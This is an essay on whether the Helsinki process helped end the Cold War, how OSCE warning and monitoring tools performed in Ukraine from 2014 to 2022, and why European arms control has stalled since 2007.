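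Barry named two remedies if a state broke the rules, inspection and the suspension of other states' obligations under the document. Suspension would have left the West less able to observe Soviet exercises. He conceded that nothing would stop the Soviets from accepting the political consequences of a violation, as they had in 1981. He wrote that the measures might influence Soviet decisions "at the margin", but that it would be naive to expect them to change the Soviet system.

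## Did the Helsinki process help end the Cold War?

The Helsinki process probably did help end the Cold War, but it had more influence on how communist rule ended, and on what replaced it, than on whether it ended. People who credit the process make three claims: that its human rights commitments strengthened dissidents and weakened communist governments, that military openness lowered fear and made later arms treaties possible, and that the CSCE gave reformers in Moscow a framework for a European settlement. Even sympathetic writers are careful not to overstate its role. In the anniversary issue of the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Walter Kemp and Christian Strohal call it an "oversimplification" to say that the Final Act paved the way for the erosion of the communist regimes.

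### How the text reached the dissidents

The signatories had promised to publish the Final Act, and the Soviet government, which regarded it as a success, printed the full text in its main newspapers in August 1975. A Soviet citizen denied an exit visa could now quote a document that Brezhnev had signed.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence of abuses against prisoners, religious believers and would-be emigrants, and sent it to the governments that had signed the Final Act. Within a year, similar groups had formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

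In Czechoslovakia, about 240 people signed Charter 77, a declaration published in January 1977. The playwright Václav Havel was one of its first three spokesmen. The signatories asked the government to respect rights it had confirmed at Helsinki, but they relied just as much on two United Nations covenants on human rights, which had recently become law in Czechoslovakia. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark point out in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe* that all of socialist Europe had ratified these covenants by 1975, before Britain, France or the United States. The signatories could therefore have cited a legal text even without the Final Act.

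Western groups took up the dissidents' reports. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes how Helsinki Watch, founded in New York in 1978, filled a gap left by the repression of the Eastern monitors. In 1982 it helped set up an International Helsinki Federation to link the national committees. These groups gave Western diplomats and the US Helsinki Commission names and details that governments often lacked. According to *Book Review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (Bloed, 2023), they became known as the "36th player" in a process of 35 states. Bloed helped establish the Dutch committee and so has a personal interest in the story.

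### What the review meetings achieved

The follow-up meetings gave the reports an audience that the Soviet government could not avoid. At Belgrade in 1977–78, Arthur Goldberg, the head of the American delegation, raised individual prisoners' cases, which many allied diplomats considered needlessly confrontational. Raising them did the prisoners little good. The concluding document left out human rights, and a Moscow court convicted Orlov two months after the meeting closed.

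At Madrid more Western governments joined in the criticism, and the final document of 1983 went further on religious freedom and trade unions. But years of public criticism evidently did not stop the Soviet state from suppressing the people who supplied the evidence. In September 1982 the three members of the Moscow Helsinki Group still at liberty in the city had already dissolved it, after the authorities opened a criminal case against one of them, a lawyer in her seventies.

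The Soviet government now wanted something from the Vienna meeting, which opened in November 1986. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Western delegations were astonished, Bloed recalls, and activists disagreed about whether the offer was a trick or a sign of real change. Western governments withheld consent until they saw improvements. Over the next two years the Soviet Union freed many political prisoners and stopped jamming the American-funded station Radio Liberty. Jewish emigration rose from under 1,000 in 1986 to about 19,000 in 1988.

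In the concluding document of January 1989, each state promised to answer other governments' questions about human rights cases and to meet with them on request. The document also scheduled three conferences, the last in Moscow. At that conference in 1991, the participants declared that human rights commitments "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs" of a state. They thereby rejected the argument, which Soviet diplomats had made since 1975, that human rights were solely an internal matter.

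Western bargaining probably explains some of the timing of these Soviet concessions, but less of the decision to change course, since the same demands had achieved almost nothing under Brezhnev.

### Did the commitments weaken communist rule?

*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas 2001) makes the best-known case that the Helsinki process helped end the Cold War. Thomas, a political scientist who interviewed dozens of officials and activists, argues that the Final Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. On this view, governments signed to gain recognition and trade, then found dissidents at home and diplomats abroad holding them to the text. Political scientists call this a boomerang effect, because a complaint that a government ignores at home comes back to it from abroad.

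Sarah Snyder (2011) puts more weight on the transnational network that the Final Act gave rise to, arguing in the *Introduction* to *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* that it contributed significantly to the end of the conflict. Part of the evidence is that Soviet officials under Gorbachev began dealing with the network directly and invited Helsinki Watch and the US Helsinki Commission to Moscow. Bloed, who admires the book, doubts that this shows influence. The Soviets needed Western support for their conference and had reason to court anyone who might provide it. Snyder also reports that the new leaders had concluded for themselves that the country could not develop without changing its human rights policy.

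Snyder even suggests 19 January 1989, when the Vienna meeting closed, as an alternative date for the end of the Cold War. That seems too early. Three days earlier, Czechoslovak police had arrested Havel at a demonstration in Prague, and a court then sent him to prison.

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the dissidents have received far too much credit. In a passage from *Uncivil Society* reproduced in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he argues that an independent civil society was more a consequence of 1989 than a cause. Only Poland had a large organised opposition, yet that year's enormous street protests took place in countries such as East Germany and Romania, where the security police had prevented one from forming. In an interview with Princeton University, he points out that the intellectuals who were heroic in 1989 had been just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, when no regime fell.

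Kotkin's own explanation starts with economics. Communist governments had promised a better life than capitalism offered, but they were falling further behind. From about 1970 Poland and East Germany borrowed Western money to modernise their industries, failed to produce goods the West would buy, and took out new loans to repay the old ones. Officials stopped believing that history was on their side. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would no longer prop up its allies, and when crowds gathered the following year, the ruling parties gave way in what Kotkin compares to a bank run.

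Timothy Garton Ash, who stood in many of those crowds, attacked the comparison to a bank run in The New York Review of Books in November 2009. He argued that states can live with large debts for a long time, and that East Germany could have survived for years if a Soviet leader had been willing to support it. The crowds also didn't behave like panicking depositors. In Prague they had an organisation, Civic Forum, which supporters of Charter 77 had helped to set up within days, and 300,000 people chanted for Havel to become president.

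Garton Ash's objection is persuasive about Czechoslovakia, but it does not show that the strong form of Thomas's argument is right, because Garton Ash also treats Gorbachev's refusal to use force as decisive, and the Final Act had not stopped the Polish government from imposing martial law in 1981. The rights commitments probably mattered most by keeping a few people in touch with one another and known abroad, so there was a credible alternative leadership when the government lost its nerve. Romania, which had disowned parts of the Vienna document as soon as it was adopted, had hardly any such people, and its revolution was the bloodiest.

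Richardson-Little and colleagues object to the Helsinki story on other grounds. They argue that many dissidents had developed their ideas about rights before 1975, from Catholic thought or from socialist promises that the state had failed to keep, rather than simply importing them from the West. In Poland, the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR), founded in 1976, avoided the language of human rights with workers and talked about factory problems instead. The Solidarity union that followed had up to ten million members, far more than any Helsinki group. Richardson-Little and colleagues still accept that dissidents and their foreign supporters used the Final Act effectively to win some room for opposition.

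The process may also have steadied the communist governments for a time. They regarded the Final Act of 1975 as a victory because it confirmed their borders and their standing as equals, and they went on claiming to honour it. The Soviet leadership presented its 1977 constitution as proof that it fully met international human rights standards. Détente also made Western loans easier to obtain, which let governments put off unpopular price rises. But the debts later left them dependent on the West, which may have hurt them in 1989.

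### Did Stockholm lead to the missile and tank treaties?

The United States had sought on-site inspection in arms agreements for more than thirty years but had rarely got it before the Stockholm Document, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspection agency. Less than fifteen months after Stockholm, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished about 2,700 American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and allowed inspectors into the places where the two countries had made, stored and deployed them. The CFE Treaty followed in November 1990.

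| | Stockholm Document (1986) | INF Treaty (1987) | CFE Treaty (1990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 35 | 2 | 22 at signature |
| What inspectors checked | Exercises and troop concentrations | Elimination of missiles, at bases and factories | Numbers of tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons |
| Scale of inspection | 5 inspections in 1987 | Rights to more than 340 in the first year | Thousands over the life of the treaty |
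| Permanent inspectors | None | Up to 30 at one plant in each country | None |
| Could the host refuse? | Not within its quota | No | Only at sites it had not declared |

This sequence suggests that one agreement led to the next. Tanner writes that Stockholm laid the groundwork for the INF and CFE treaties and even the treaty on German unification. When the Soviets accepted inspection in August 1986, a Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the change could have "heavy implications" for other negotiations.

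But Moscow offered to let inspectors watch it destroy missiles before it agreed to let them visit military exercises. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times reported, General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said on West Berlin television that the Soviet Union would destroy its SS-20 missiles in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same. Chervov was explaining Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, announced the month before. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace that plan to work by the General Staff in the spring of 1985, more than a year before the Stockholm agreement.

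Savranskaya and Blanton explain the later steps mainly by what Gorbachev wanted from Washington. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying an INF agreement to a deal on space weapons, because Reagan would soon leave office. The next month the Soviets proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the Americans would accept on their own territory. The National Security Archive (2019) likewise finds that most proposals for still more intrusive inspection came from the Soviets.

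These developments seem more likely to share a common cause than to have led to one another. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, could not do so without Western trust, and accepted inspection in several negotiations at once. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator at Stockholm, supports this reading in *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, a 1994 Federation of American Scientists interview. He had suggested accepting one or two inspections a year because they would convince the West of Soviet good intentions without any military disadvantage, but he says the larger motive was economic.

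Stockholm may still have made the INF inspections easier to agree on. Hotta finds that Gorbachev's announcement of January 1986 did not at first change Soviet diplomacy much, so Stockholm was an early case of the new policy leading to a signed commitment. Gorbachev also had to settle the argument at home, where Grinevsky remembers Marshal Akhromeyev "exploding" in the Politburo over threats to military security and Gorbachev mediating until everyone agreed. After that, Soviet officers could hardly argue that foreign inspectors were unacceptable in principle. Even without Stockholm, though, the United States would almost certainly have insisted on inspection in the INF Treaty.

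The connection with the CFE Treaty is better documented. Lynn Hansen, a US negotiator, said the two influences on the talks were the INF Treaty and the shared experience of Stockholm, and that for the Europeans Stockholm was "every bit as important". All the states in the CFE talks had taken part in the Stockholm system, whereas only the two superpowers had carried out INF inspections. The French in particular disliked borrowing INF terminology. By then European officers had practical experience to draw on. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, reviewed the first 18 inspections and found that states had generally wanted to follow the rules, though some were rumoured to have neglected the spirit of them.

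Stockholm shaped the CFE inspections more than it caused the cuts. In May 1986, four months before the Stockholm agreement, NATO set up a task force to plan a proposal on conventional weapons. The MBFR talks had failed for more than a decade. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*, a chapter of official American history, and its sequel attribute the end of the deadlock to Gorbachev's concession that the side with more weapons should give up more.

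It is harder to show that openness itself lowered fear. Western governments were less afraid by 1989, but Gorbachev had also promised in December 1988 to withdraw six tank divisions and 50,000 troops from Central Europe. Inspectors could confirm that an exercise was not preparation for an attack, but a withdrawal removed some of the forces an attack would need. Gorbachev seems to have learned about Western fears largely from conversation. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher told him that the Soviet military posture, together with memories of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, made Western Europeans feel threatened. Savranskaya and Blanton report that this moved him and that he mentioned it repeatedly in the Politburo. The exchange illustrates the thinking behind common security, but it took place in a private meeting in Moscow, not at the CSCE.

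### A framework for Moscow's reformers

Gorbachev spoke of a "common European home", in which East and West would keep different systems but share rules and institutions. The CSCE suited this idea because the Soviet Union already belonged to it as an equal, which it could never be in NATO or the European Community. Richardson-Little and colleagues describe how Gorbachev made human rights central to the proposal in 1989, and how reformers inside the ruling parties used the language of human rights against their own bureaucracies. Eastern governments had planned a socialist declaration of human rights as propaganda, and reformers used the project for their own purposes.

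The Final Act's clearest effect on the 1990 settlement concerned Germany. Moscow opposed letting a united Germany belong to NATO. At a summit in Washington on 31 May, President George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev that the Helsinki principles let every state choose its own alliances, and asked whether this applied to Germany. Gorbachev agreed, which visibly alarmed his advisers. Because Principle I contains that right, he could present a large concession as applying a rule Moscow had accepted fifteen years earlier. The treaty on German unification that September also referred to the Final Act.

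The CSCE summit planned for Paris that November gave the arms negotiators a deadline too, because Bush had said he would not attend unless the CFE Treaty was ready to sign. With a month left, the two sides still disagreed about how to count the places open to inspection, so Hansen and a Soviet colleague, Gennadiy Yefstaviyev, wrote the last parts of the inspection rules alone in a New York hotel room. They finished in time, but other governments resented that the superpowers had settled the matter between themselves. In Paris, Bush noted that communist governments had once jailed or persecuted three of the leaders present for exercising their Helsinki rights.

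Still, Gorbachev had other reasons to let Germany unite. Garton Ash emphasises the hope that West German money would help modernise the Soviet economy. The framework Moscow would have preferred was also never created. Mary Elise Sarotte, whose history of 1989 Garton Ash reviews, examines several abandoned plans, including a pan-European security system built around two German states. Instead, the Soviet Union got a united Germany in NATO and a CSCE with a small secretariat in Prague, a conflict prevention centre in Vienna and an election office in Warsaw. The Helsinki process gave the Soviet reformers terms on which to retreat, and perhaps made the retreat easier to defend at home, but not the settlement they had hoped for.

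### What evidence could separate the accounts

The order of events suggests that the Final Act of 1975 did not create human rights dissent. The movement began in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, spread to Poland and Czechoslovakia in the 1970s, and reached East Germany and Bulgaria only in the 1980s. But the cluster of new groups in 1976 and 1977 fits Thomas's argument, since several took their name and their task from the Final Act.

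In The New York Review of Books, Garton Ash summarises the historian Mark Kramer's research in Soviet and East European archives on how Moscow and its allies influenced each other. Kramer finds that until 1988 Soviet reforms influenced the allies far more than the allies influenced Moscow. In 1989 the influence ran both ways, and from 1990 the example of Eastern Europe encouraged the Soviet republics to break away. This counts against the idea that Eastern European dissidents forced Gorbachev to begin reforming, but they may still have played a large role once he had loosened control.

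Comparing countries that signed the Final Act with countries that didn't is of limited use, because all seven members of the Warsaw Pact signed it on the same day. Albania was the only European state that stayed out of the CSCE in 1975, and its communist government also fell, but after those of its neighbours. China's leaders had no Helsinki commitments, and in June 1989 they crushed the protests in Beijing and kept power. But unlike several Eastern European governments, they did not depend on a foreign army for their survival, so China's different path may have had nothing to do with its lack of Helsinki commitments.

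Archives have helped most in explaining decisions by top leaders. For example, they show that on the day the Berlin Wall opened, the Soviet Politburo was worrying about secession in the Baltic republics and did not discuss Germany. The Soviet General Staff's records would be the most useful for assessing the claim about military openness, since they might show whether the Stockholm inspections changed officers' minds before the INF Treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton note that these records are still closed.

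Twenty years after 1989, Garton Ash complained that historians had learned little new about why ordinary people came out on the streets. They would need to know this to judge how far the dissidents' example reached. Research has since moved in that direction. Pap (2025), reviewing a volume on the CSCE edited by Badalassi and Snyder, describes a deliberate turn away from leaders such as Kissinger towards activists and middle-ranking diplomats. Such research can show who read the Final Act and what they did with it, but it cannot show what Gorbachev would have done if nobody had read it.

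## What warning and monitoring tools did the OSCE build, and how did they perform in Ukraine?

After 1990 the participating States gave the CSCE permanent offices, a fuller exchange of military information, and a procedure by which any state could ask another to explain its troop movements. In Ukraine these tools produced a lot of information and some relief for civilians near the front, but they did not stop the war that began in 2014 or the full-scale invasion of 2022. Russia stayed away when Ukraine used the procedure to ask about Russian troops near the Ukrainian border. Five weeks after the 2022 invasion began, Russia ended the OSCE's monitoring mission by refusing to renew its mandate.

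### How the conference became an organisation

The Charter of Paris of November 1990 created a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, initially to support the exchange of military information. Because of wars in Yugoslavia and the former Soviet Union, the states soon needed more than that. At a summit in Helsinki in July 1992, they set up the Forum for Security Co-operation, where delegates negotiate and review military measures. They also created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities, whose holder is supposed to warn governments of ethnic tensions before fighting starts. In 1993 they added a committee of ambassadors, which became the Permanent Council in late 1994. Diplomats could now raise a problem in any week instead of waiting for the next follow-up meeting, although the Forum and the Council still decided by consensus.

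From 1992 the organisation also sent civilian missions to places where fighting had broken out or seemed likely. Most were small teams that talked to the parties and reported to Vienna. Tanner (2022), in *The OSCE and peacekeeping track record and outlook*, points out that only the Kosovo Verification Mission of 1998–99 had monitored a ceasefire before Ukraine. The ceasefire collapsed, and the monitors left Kosovo days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia.

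The Moscow Mechanism of 1991, a procedure for investigating human rights abuses, does not require consensus. If a government refuses to invite a team of experts, the state that asked can send up to three rapporteurs anyway, provided that five other states support it. The accused government can still keep the rapporteurs out. In its guide to these procedures, the OSCE (2011) lists seven uses, including one in 1993 when Yugoslavia refused the visas. In 2011 Belarus would not co-operate, so a rapporteur requested by 14 states gathered evidence in Vilnius, Warsaw and other cities. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 45 states used the mechanism, without needing Russia's consent, to commission a report on violations of the laws of war.

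### What the Vienna Document requires

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, and the states revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The last revision ended an 11-year deadlock, according to the OSCE's article *Vienna Document 2011*.

Each December the states exchange data on their land and air forces for the coming year, including their organisation, peacetime locations, and numbers of troops and heavy weapons. They also report their defence plans and budgets. NATO had asked for such an exchange at Stockholm but failed to get it.

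States must still announce large exercises 42 days ahead, but the threshold is lower than it was in 1986. If an exercise reaches any of the figures in the table, the state holding it must give notice or invite observers.

| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
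| Artillery pieces of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a landing or parachute drop | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The document also limits each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three calendar years.

*Back to the Future?* (Schaller 2018) distinguishes two ways governments can check on one another, inspections and evaluation visits. Inspections keep the Stockholm limits of four officers per team and three inspections a year in each state. In an evaluation visit, which the Stockholm rules did not include, up to three officers go to a unit's base to check the annual data. Each state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to 15 visits, so a state with 150 units must accept three.

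Schaller describes several ways around the rules. The thresholds suited the exercises of the early 1990s, which were larger than most exercises today. No advance notice is due for a "snap" exercise, which commanders order without warning their own troops. The document does not cover drones or naval forces. A state can also split a large exercise into smaller ones with separate commanders, because the thresholds apply only to troops under a single command. American negotiators defended that condition in 1986 because it made exercises easier to verify.

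Russia announced about 12,700 troops for its 2017 Zapad exercise, just below the number that would have required it to invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was far higher.

### How a state can question unusual military activity

Notices and calendars cover exercises that a government is willing to announce. Chapter III of the Vienna Document, on risk reduction, deals with unscheduled activity. It applies when a state's forces do something unusual and militarily significant outside their normal peacetime locations. The procedure has four steps:

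- Request: A worried state asks the other to explain the activity. All the other participating States receive a copy.
- Reply: The other state has 48 hours to answer, and its answer also goes to everyone.
- Meeting: If the answer is unsatisfactory or does not come, the first state can ask for a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. The state that holds the OSCE chair presides, and other interested states may attend.
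- Joint meeting: Either side can then take the matter to a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, where every state has a seat. The session can recommend ways to calm the situation.

A determined government can complete all of this in about a week. But the joint session decides by consensus, so the state whose troops caused the alarm can block any recommendation. There is also no automatic consequence for failing to answer. A government that gets no answer and wants to check for itself has to request an ordinary inspection, subject to the usual quota.

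Austria was the first to use the procedure, in June 1991, when the Yugoslav army was fighting in Slovenia near the Austrian border. Another clause of Chapter III lets a state invite foreign officers to visit an area and settle their doubts.

### The procedure in use, 2014–22

Ukraine used the clause on invitations within days of Russia's seizure of Crimea. From 5 March 2014, thirty states sent 56 unarmed officers and officials. The group tried several times to enter the peninsula, but armed men turned them back at checkpoints and once fired warning shots. Ukraine also asked Russia to explain its movements near the border, and Russia denied that anything unusual was happening.

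Inspectors had better access to the rest of Ukraine. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits there, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Vienna Document*. But the work had become dangerous. In April, separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and its Ukrainian escorts, and held most of them for eight days.

In the spring of 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine. Ukraine invoked Chapter III, and the OSCE held a meeting on 10 April that Russia did not attend. The Russian defence minister publicly described the movements as exercises in response to NATO. On 22 April he ordered the troops back to their bases, though they left much of their equipment behind.

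The next build-up began that autumn. Graef writes that Russia stopped admitting Vienna Document inspectors in January 2022, citing COVID-19. Latvia had tried to arrange an inspection that month. On 10 February, the three Baltic states asked Belarus about the Russian troops who had arrived there for a joint exercise, Allied Resolve. Belarus replied, but Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient", according to an older version of the encyclopaedia entry *Vienna Document*.

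Ukraine sent Russia its own request on 11 February, asking for "detailed explanations" of activity near its territory and in Crimea. Russia did not answer within the 48-hour deadline. On 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting, but Russia attended neither that meeting nor the joint session on 18 February. At the joint session, six days before the invasion, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

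Belarus had meanwhile been more forthcoming with Ukraine. On 14 February the two defence ministers agreed on steps to reduce the risk of conflict, including a visit by the Ukrainian minister to Allied Resolve. Ten days later, Russian forces attacked towards Kyiv from Belarusian territory. If the agreement had any effect, it made an attack from the north look less likely than it was.

Russia's silence was weak evidence of what it intended, because it had also skipped the meeting in April 2021 and then withdrawn its troops. Its refusal to answer showed that it was not trying to reassure anyone, but a government that was bluffing would not have tried to either. By February 2022, Western governments were relying on satellite images and intercepted messages. The procedure gave Ukraine a formal record that Russia had broken its word and gave 57 governments an occasion to discuss the evidence, but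 it could not give them access to the troops.

Schaller had suggested a stronger version in 2018. A special representative for risk reduction, based at the Conflict Prevention Centre, would mediate and could recommend sending a multinational fact-finding team. But Schaller thought the states should ideally approve such a team unanimously, which would have let Russia block it in 2022.

### How the Special Monitoring Mission began

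The OSCE's largest effort in Ukraine was the Special Monitoring Mission (SMM), which operated from March 2014 to March 2022. Switzerland, which held the OSCE chair in 2014, proposed the mission to the UN Security Council on 24 February, just before the Russian operation in Crimea began. *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of the mission's first five years, recounts that talks on the mission stalled several times and that foreign ministers and heads of state had to intervene.

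The states adopted the mandate on 21 March, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea. They reached agreement partly by leaving the mission's area vague, so that Western governments could say "Ukraine" included Crimea and Russia could say it did not. The first monitors reached Kyiv within 24 hours of the decision, but they never worked in Crimea.

The OSCE monitors' task in Ukraine was to report on security, establish the facts about specific incidents, and encourage dialogue. The mission's first head was Ertuğrul Apakan, a Turkish diplomat. In *The Ukrainian crisis*, he and Sporrer stress that all 57 OSCE states, including Russia and Ukraine, supported the mandate.

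Governments expected a short deployment to calm political tensions, but within weeks Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army in the Donbas, the industrial region in the east. Neukirch writes that representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the OSCE agreed on a ceasefire protocol in Minsk on 5 September 2014. The protocol and a second agreement in February 2015 made the OSCE responsible for monitoring the ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons.

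*Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025), which draws on interviews with former staff and officials, traces many later problems to this change of task. The states feared they could not reach consensus again, so they never rewrote the mandate. The Minsk agreements did not define a ceasefire violation or specify exactly where the line between the two sides ran. Monitors therefore had to check whether artillery had moved back a set distance from a line whose position was disputed.

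### Staff, cameras and drones

By 24 January 2022 the mission had 1,301 members, according to the OSCE's *Status Report* (2022). They included 680 unarmed civilian monitors from 43 states, about 515 of whom worked in the east. The United States supplied the most, 57, and Russia supplied 25. The mission cost roughly €100 million a year.

The mission had grown faster than its administration. Friedrich and Mackiewicz found that in 2016 it managed to spend only 60 per cent of its planned budget. Most monitors were on loan from their governments, which did not always have the right people to lend. In the early years, some highly qualified staff drove armoured cars, while the mission lacked specialists who could interpret drone images.

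To see places that patrols could not safely reach, the monitors used small drones near the front, long-range drones, satellite images, and fixed cameras that kept recording at night. The OSCE says no international organisation had monitored a conflict with such a range of equipment before. Both sides interfered with the equipment. In the two weeks before 24 January 2022, the mission reported 101 cases in which its drones lost their signal, most of them probably because of jamming, and three in which someone appeared to have shot at them.

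The mission also reported 20 restrictions on the movement of its ground patrols in those two weeks, all in areas outside Ukrainian government control. Monitors could work more freely on the government side, so they saw more of what Ukrainian forces did than of what their opponents did.

The most serious gap in monitoring was at the border with Russia. Ukraine did not control about 400 km of it, and the second Minsk agreement dropped a provision for monitoring it. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points until 2021, but Russia limited what its observers could see even there. Satellite images showed some of the troops and weapons that crossed elsewhere.

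### What the monitors counted

The mission published a report nearly every day that counted ceasefire violations. The count included explosions, bursts of gunfire, projectiles in flight, muzzle flashes and illumination flares, so a single exchange of fire could add dozens. The count also depended on where the patrols and cameras were. The figures are therefore better for following trends than for measuring how much fighting took place.

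Between 2016 and 2021 the mission recorded more than 1.5 million violations. The yearly count peaked at about 400,000 in 2017. The Kyiv Post reported that it fell from 299,633 in 2019 to 134,767 in 2020. Almost all of that drop came after a new truce took effect on 27 July 2020. The monitors recorded an average of 623 violations a day before that date and 33 a day for the rest of the year.

The truce weakened gradually. By early August 2021, the mission had counted 48,749 violations since the truce began, according to Ostro.info's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021). Only about 5,000 of these occurred in 2020, so the average for 2021 up to that point was about 200 a day. A senior OSCE envoy told reporters that the daily average in December 2021 was roughly five times that of a year earlier (Ukrinform's *OSCE*).

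The shelling then rose sharply just before the invasion. On 18 February 2022, monitors recorded 591 ceasefire violations in the Donetsk region and 975 in the Luhansk region, the highest daily total of the year so far, according to The Moscow Times' *OSCE Reports 1,500 Ceasefire Violations in East Ukraine* (2022). The increase was a warning that the situation in the Donbas was getting worse, but it gave little indication of the size of the coming attack, because most of the invading troops were in Russia, Belarus and Crimea, where the mission had no monitors.

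The mission reported where shells landed and sometimes the direction they had come from, but it did not say which side had broken the ceasefire, so each side could use the totals against the other. On 17 February a Russian diplomat told the Permanent Council that monitors had registered about 10,000 violations since the start of the year, then spoke of shelling that targeted cities in the Donbas (TASS's *OSCE registered almost 10,000 ceasefire violations in Donbass this year* (2022)). He implied that Ukraine was to blame, which the mission had not said.

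### Local truces and repairs

Water pipes, power lines and gas mains crossed the front, and crews could not repair them under fire. The monitors arranged "windows of silence", in which commanders on both sides promised to hold their fire at a particular place for a few hours. Monitors then stayed nearby to see whether the commanders kept their promise.

The Donetsk Filtration Station, which lay between the two armies, supplied water to 380,000 people on both sides. In January 2022 the mission was still arranging local ceasefires so that the station's staff could run it. In the first three and a half weeks of that year, the mission also helped crews maintain or repair eight other pieces of infrastructure.

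*Localized Ceasefires*, a paper on the mission's work from 2014 to 2022, notes that the original mandate did not mention these local truces. They probably worked better than the general ceasefire because they required so little of each side. Each covered one site for a short time, civilians on both sides needed the water or power, and it was easy to tell whether the shooting had stopped.

### The dangers and the end of the mission

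Separatists abducted two teams of monitors, eight people in all, in late May 2014 and held them for about a month. In April 2017 a mission vehicle hit a mine in the Luhansk region, killing Joseph Stone, an American paramedic. Friedrich and Mackiewicz write that governments became less willing to expose their staff to danger after Stone's death, although patrols close to the front were essential for confirming incidents. Advocates of arming the monitors thought it would make them safer, but a former leader of the mission questioned what use a gun would be against artillery.

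The mission evacuated its international staff in late February and early March 2022. Many Ukrainian employees stayed, and one of them, Maryna Fenina, died in Russian shelling in Kharkiv. On 31 March Russia objected to extending the mandate, which was enough to end it under the consensus rule (Wittkowsky 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*).

The authorities in Russian-occupied areas detained several of the mission's Ukrainian staff. In September 2022 a court in occupied Luhansk sentenced two of them, Dmytro Shabanov and Maksym Petrov, to 13 years in prison for treason. In 2024 a court in occupied Donetsk sentenced a third, Vadym Golda, to 14 years. All three had been doing work that Russia had approved in 2014 and again each time the mandate was extended.

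### What did monitoring achieve without enforcement?

Tanner calls the mission one of the OSCE's few recent successes because it worked much like a peacekeeping force in places where no other organisation could. He also led the project team for the OSCE's own study, so he was partly judging work he knew from the inside. Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021), in *The OSCE's special monitoring mission to Ukraine*, examine Ukrainian criticism of the mission and still conclude that it helped to reduce the fighting between 2014 and 2019. They credit its large, constant presence and its improving methods, despite Russian sabotage and a shortage of resources.

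Many Ukrainians became critical of the OSCE's monitoring mission. It was tied to the Minsk agreements, which they saw as terms Russia had imposed while it was winning on the battlefield. Because the monitors would not say which side was guilty, they seemed to treat Ukraine and its attacker alike, and some Ukrainians suspected the Russian monitors of spying. People living near the front sometimes asked what the mission was for, and its staff did not always have an answer. Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that the mission unintentionally stabilised a violent status quo and let foreign governments feel they had dealt with the conflict.

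The truce of July 2020 is probably the best evidence of how much the monitors could do. Violations fell by about 95 per cent almost at once because the sides had agreed to shoot less. The monitoring mission was essentially the same before and after. Monitoring may have helped the truce last, since each side could check the other's behaviour, but it had not produced the same restraint in earlier years.

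Verjee (2022) argues that the inability to assign responsibility and the failure to act on violations substantially weakened the monitoring. But if the monitors had named the guilty side, the separatists could have responded by closing their territory to patrols. Some specialists also think that monitors do more good by keeping the parties in contact than by policing them. Blame alone would probably not have changed Russian policy. From March 2015, the European Union made lifting its economic sanctions depend on full implementation of the Minsk agreements, but it renewed them every six months at much the same level, so Russia was neither rewarded when violations fell nor penalized when they rose.

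The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* recommends attaching consequences to violations instead of only counting them. Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest that sanctions should return automatically once violations pass an agreed level, or that armed troops should back up the unarmed monitors. An automatic penalty would need a definition of a violation, an agreed line on the map and a finding about who fired, none of which the Special Monitoring Mission had in more than seven years of work.

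## Why have the OSCE and European arms control stalled since 2007?

Russia and the NATO states never agreed on how to replace the Cold War arms limits, and after 2007 they suspended or left one agreement after another. Russia took most of these steps and also went to war with two of its neighbours. The United States left two treaties, and NATO's members declined to ratify a third. Because the OSCE decides by consensus, a single government in a dispute could then block decisions about its missions, budget and leadership. On 4 December 2026 the OSCE's ministers ended a meeting in Lugano without agreeing who would chair the organisation in 2027.

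### The treaty that NATO would not ratify

The CFE Treaty of 1990 allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal numbers of heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact dissolved less than eight months after the signing. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted toward the eastern side's limit under the treaty.

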